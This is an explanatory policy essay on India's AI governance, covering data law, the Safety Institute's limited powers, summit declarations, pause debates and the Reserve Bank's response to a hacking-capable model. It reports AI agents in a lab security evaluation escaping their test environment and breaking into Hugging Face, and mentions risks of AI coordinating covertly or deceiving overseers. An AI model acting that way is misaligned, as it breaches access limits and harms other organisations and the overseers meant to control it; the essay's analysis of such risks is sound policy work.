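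But neither instrument does much to regulate how a model behaves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the Mission imposes no duties and that the DPDP Act mainly covers source data, its retention and its erasure. A model trained entirely on lawful data can still help a fraudster write convincing messages. In the earlier farm-loan chatbot example, the Act would protect the income details a farmer types in but would not require the founders to check the interest rates the chatbot gives.

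Two provisions come closer to regulating behaviour. Organisations must keep personal data accurate if they will use it to make a decision about someone, which could matter when a lender relies on an AI credit score. Only companies that the government designates as "significant" must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights over their data. Both provisions are limited to personal data.

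On present evidence, the two instruments govern what goes into AI models far more than what comes out. In the same thread, Podar writes that American controls on chip exports persuaded him that compute governance, or steering AI development through access to computing power, can have a large effect. He also worried that Washington's aim was to slow China down rather than to make AI safer. His view suggests that MeitY could use the Mission to make safety tests a condition of subsidised chips, though he is not known to have proposed this. This would need no new statute, since a developer that disliked the terms could pay the market price. But it would reach only the developers who want the subsidy, and the companies with the most capable models do not need it.

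## What India's stance means for frontier AI safety

A handful of mostly American and Chinese companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. India mainly uses their models. Podar is not known to have written about how India should respond to these models, so this section relies on his general views. Most of them are in one long forum comment on a proposal to pause AI development. The comment probably dates from late 2024, because it mentions a "recent" report by a United Nations advisory body.

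### Existential risk in Indian policy

In that comment, Podar cites draft laws, frameworks and national strategies as his basis for writing that policy discussion "rarely includes X-risks" (existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future). He adds that only a very small minority of civil society groups seem concerned.

India's main framework largely fits this description. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) do not discuss existential risk. They come closest in the introduction, which cites a survey of AI researchers to note that some experts expect AI to outperform people at scientific research and creative work within a decade. The guidelines do not mention that more than a third of the survey's respondents also gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

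The committee lists "loss of control over AI systems" as one of six categories of risk, and warns that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It wants people to be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. Where AI acts too fast for that, as in algorithmic trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. For critical sectors, it also suggests regular testing and audit trails. These are sensible safeguards for a bank or a power grid, but they depend on the organisation running the system still being able to switch it off. The committee has no plan for a model that deceives its overseers or escapes its developer's servers.

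Human oversight also depends on the overseer's independent judgment. An official who approves whatever the software recommends would formally meet the committee's recommendation but add no safety. Podar worries about over-reliance on AI and mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile warning to be false. Podar writes that Petrov had automatic detection systems too, but reached his own conclusion.

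A bigger obstacle is the committee's test for action, which has India assess risks from "empirical evidence of harm" and tells regulators to prioritize "real and present harm". This test works for deepfakes, which leave victims and police reports, but nobody can collect such evidence about extinction, so regulators would have to learn from near misses.

There have since been some near misses. In September 2026, Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, described one with Joshi in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Ravindran and Joshi (2026) report that about 1,200 AI agents at a leading lab exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a security evaluation, and that some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The lab took about two months to fully understand what had happened. Ravindran and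 Joshi now want independent checks, tiered access to powerful models and mandatory incident reports, which go well beyond the voluntary measures of 2025.

The New Delhi Declaration supports Podar's observation more clearly. Governments adopted it in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes its seven pillars, which include access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth and science. None is specifically about frontier models or catastrophic risk. India had already signed a stronger text, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

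Indian officials chose this change of emphasis. In December 2025 Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, told the Oxford Policy Pod that India was moving the global discussion from "Safety" to "Impact". Ravindran defended the choice in a June 2026 interview with Carnegie India, arguing that existential risk was the wrong place to start. He has a point, since a government with little AI of its own has more reason to attend a summit about access than one about the dangers of other countries' models. But a summit that starts with access still has to address those dangers, and this one barely addressed them.

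Podar's remark about civil society has held up less well, at least in India. Social Policy Research Foundation's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025) discusses frontier models that could severely threaten public safety and global security. Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* (2026) calls for working plans to deal with "out of control" AI systems. Both publishers are think tanks, though, and don't make government policy.

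### Why a pause is hard to sell

Podar thinks supporters of an AI pause underestimate the politics, though he does not reject the idea outright. Officials would anger technology companies and have to explain to voters why they were stopping progress in a popular industry. They would need a "trigger event" to justify so extreme a step. Whoever proposes a pause might look weak, and the proposal could make the technology seem even more important.

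He also has practical objections to a pause. Governments have only weak ways to check whether others are complying. Supporters should say when development could resume, but there is no agreed definition of acceptable AI behaviour by which to decide that. A pause would also hurt the countries that stand to gain most from AI, or think they do, many of which he places in the Global South.

The Indian government's position fits this last point. According to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), the government sees no reason to slow the country's AI efforts, because they focus on applications and on models suited to people's needs. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider adoption a more immediate concern for India than any existential threat from AI.

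Supporters of a pause can reply that they want to stop only the largest training runs, not the use of AI. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, makes an Indian proposal of this kind in Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*. He suggests an international cap on computing power set 100,000 times higher than what India's language models were using. The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. India could keep building for years before reaching it, and the fixed term gives governments a date for deciding whether to resume. Verification may also be easier than Podar suggests, because the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. And if the danger is real, India would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, despite having had little say in the decisions that caused it.

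The proposal has two weaknesses. A cap so far above Indian models might also be above what the leading labs use now, and so limit only later models. Waslekar also expects that a handful of ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese, might stay outside the agreement, and it is most important that a cap bind these companies. T.K. Arun, a former Economic Times editor, thinks India lacks the standing to press them, and argues in *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* (2025) that India needs cutting-edge models of its own before it can have a serious voice.

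A cap's effect on India depends on which uses of AI would benefit the country most. Crop advice, translation and tutoring mostly need wider use of existing models, which a cap would not affect. But if the big gains are in medicine or science and need much stronger models, India would lose them too, because it buys most of its AI from the companies that would have to stop building such models. Podar's objection is therefore fairly weak against a high cap, though it is strong against a general pause.

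### Agreeing on words without definitions

Podar complains that the phrase "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric AI" invites each regulator to write its own definitions. His complaint also applies well to the summit's Declaration, which describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as foundational to trust. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the Declaration, only voluntary initiatives.

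India's own framework has the same gap. The Guidelines' glossary defines 28 terms, including "deepfake" and "federated learning", but not "safe", "trustworthy" or "loss of control". Its entry for the AI Safety Institute gives the institute's purpose as promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation", which leaves the institute to define those words. An Indian official can use "safety" to mean testing for caste bias, while an American lab uses it to mean keeping a model inside its test environment. Both are worth doing, but a country could do only the first and still report that it was making AI safe.

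Vague wording did help bring governments together. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations backed the text, including the United States and China. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris a year earlier. One of the two would probably have rejected a text that defined safety precisely enough to test, but the vague wording doesn't require either of them to change anything.

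Some Indian commentators want the country to define AI safety for itself. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. The industry experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) want a framework suited to India's languages and scale, rather than a copy of the voluntary pact that President Trump and leading technology companies signed that September. Podar would probably share the first worry, since he warns about leaving technical questions open. But a separate Indian definition would add to the patchwork he complains about unless it came with tests that other countries could use.

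### What the Safety Institute can do with a failed test

On his forum profile, Podar lists "What do we do after auditing an AI model?" among the questions he would like help with. He is unsure partly because researchers often can't trace a bad result to its cause, but a developer can respond without knowing the cause. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic kept Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their systems. Restricting access limits the damage without repairing the model, and much of product safety works the same way. The harder part of Podar's question is who can make an unwilling developer respond.

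The IndiaAI Safety Institute has no power to demand access to a model, order a fix or delay a release. Its role is advisory, and enforcement stays with the sector regulators. The Guidelines still give it a broad remit: testing AI systems, drafting standards, studying emerging risks, training officials and representing India in the international network of such institutes. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office coordinates work at universities and other partners.

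Some of its early supporters wanted it that way. In August 2024 Carnegie India argued that national capacity for testing could help "counteract burdensome regulation". The design is also practical, because India's AI researchers already work at universities and a new central laboratory would have to compete for them. But the spokes have their own teaching and research to do, and the hub can't order them to drop it when a worrying model comes out.

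The institute has little public output on frontier models. Its best-documented work is the Mission's eight safety projects. In December 2025, The Pioneer's *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast* found no unified national safety standards or audit framework. Nine months later, Ravindran and Joshi wrote that India still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". That job is close to what a safety institute is for, and Ravindran chaired the committee that set out this institute's functions.

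### A foreign model that can hack

Suppose the institute tests an American chatbot on sale in India and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer disputes the finding and keeps selling it. Several Indian bodies could act, and the Guidelines describe many of their powers.

| Body | What it could do | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Advise MeitY and publish the result | None of its own | Cannot compel anyone |
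| CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | Issue warnings, demand information and enforce incident reports within six hours | IT Act and 2022 Directions | The duty to report begins with an incident, and an ability is not an incident |
| National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre | Require safeguards in sectors such as energy and telecoms | IT Act and 2014 Rules | Reaches the operators, not the developer |
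| Reserve Bank of India | Tell banks to avoid the model or strengthen their defences | Banking Regulation Act | Reaches financial firms only |
| Central Consumer Protection Authority | Penalise misleading claims or order the withdrawal of a dangerous service | Consumer Protection Act | Protects buyers, while the likely victims are other people |
| MeitY | Block the app or website in India | Section 69A of the IT Act | Cannot change the model or stop its use abroad |

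MeitY has the strongest power. Section 69A lets the central government block online content for reasons including national security and public order, and the government used it in 2020 to ban TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. The threat of losing such a large market might persuade the developer to add safeguards. But no body in the table has a clear power to order changes to the model or hold back its worldwide release. The permission rule of 1 March 2024 would have given MeitY a say before launch, but it was aimed at unreliable answers, so it might not have covered a reliable model that was good at hacking.

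Blocking the chatbot could even make India less safe. An attacker in another country could still use it against an Indian hospital, while the hospital's security team could no longer use it to look for weaknesses. For this danger, India gains more from strengthening the likely targets and getting its defenders access to the model.

Business Standard quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured, who wants an independent regulator that can demand tests and delay unsafe releases. In the same article, Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm. He would make rules for uses such as hiring and credit binding now. This approach works when harm comes from a particular use in India, but a hacking model can cause harm without any Indian company deploying it.

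MeitY prefers to let sector regulators lead. In Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), ministry sources explain that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector, so no sector regulator is responsible for it.

### The Reserve Bank's response to Mythos

India faced a version of this case after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met senior bankers and regulators to discuss the threat. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reports that the authorities called the risks unprecedented but said systems remained secure.

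The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sent an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats to commercial banks on 27 April and to payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) goes through it clause by clause. Under the advisory, banks should assume that attackers will get in, patch critical flaws faster and rehearse their response to AI-driven attacks. They should also treat any AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, giving it as little access as possible, requiring approval for its actions and keeping complete logs. These are among the most concrete Indian measures against loss of control, and are much more specific than the Guidelines.

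In June the Reserve Bank went further, telling banks and other regulated firms to assess the gaps in their AI preparedness, get their boards to approve the assessment and submit a dated action plan by the end of the month, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*. A bank would be unwise to treat this as optional, because the Reserve Bank inspects banks and can issue binding orders under the Banking Regulation Act, as it did in its *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026) directions for payments banks.

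Other officials sought access to Mythos. In July Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that India was in talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. He estimated that India could do 60% to 70% of the testing with models it already had (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). CERT-In had access by early November, seven months after the announcement, which is longer than an attacker with a similar model would have waited.

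The Reserve Bank's demand was a response to Mythos, which only partly fits Podar's idea of a trigger event. Mythos prompted Indian officials to act within weeks, before any known attack on an Indian bank, so a demonstrated ability can be enough to prompt action. But Podar was describing events that would let a politician defend an extreme step, and asking banks to patch their software is a modest step that few voters would oppose.

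The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to what he had in mind, because AI agents had escaped their test environment and damaged another company. It helped persuade Ravindran to support mandatory reporting in September, and Vaishnaw came to support a law the following month. Even so, the government has shown no sign of supporting a pause.
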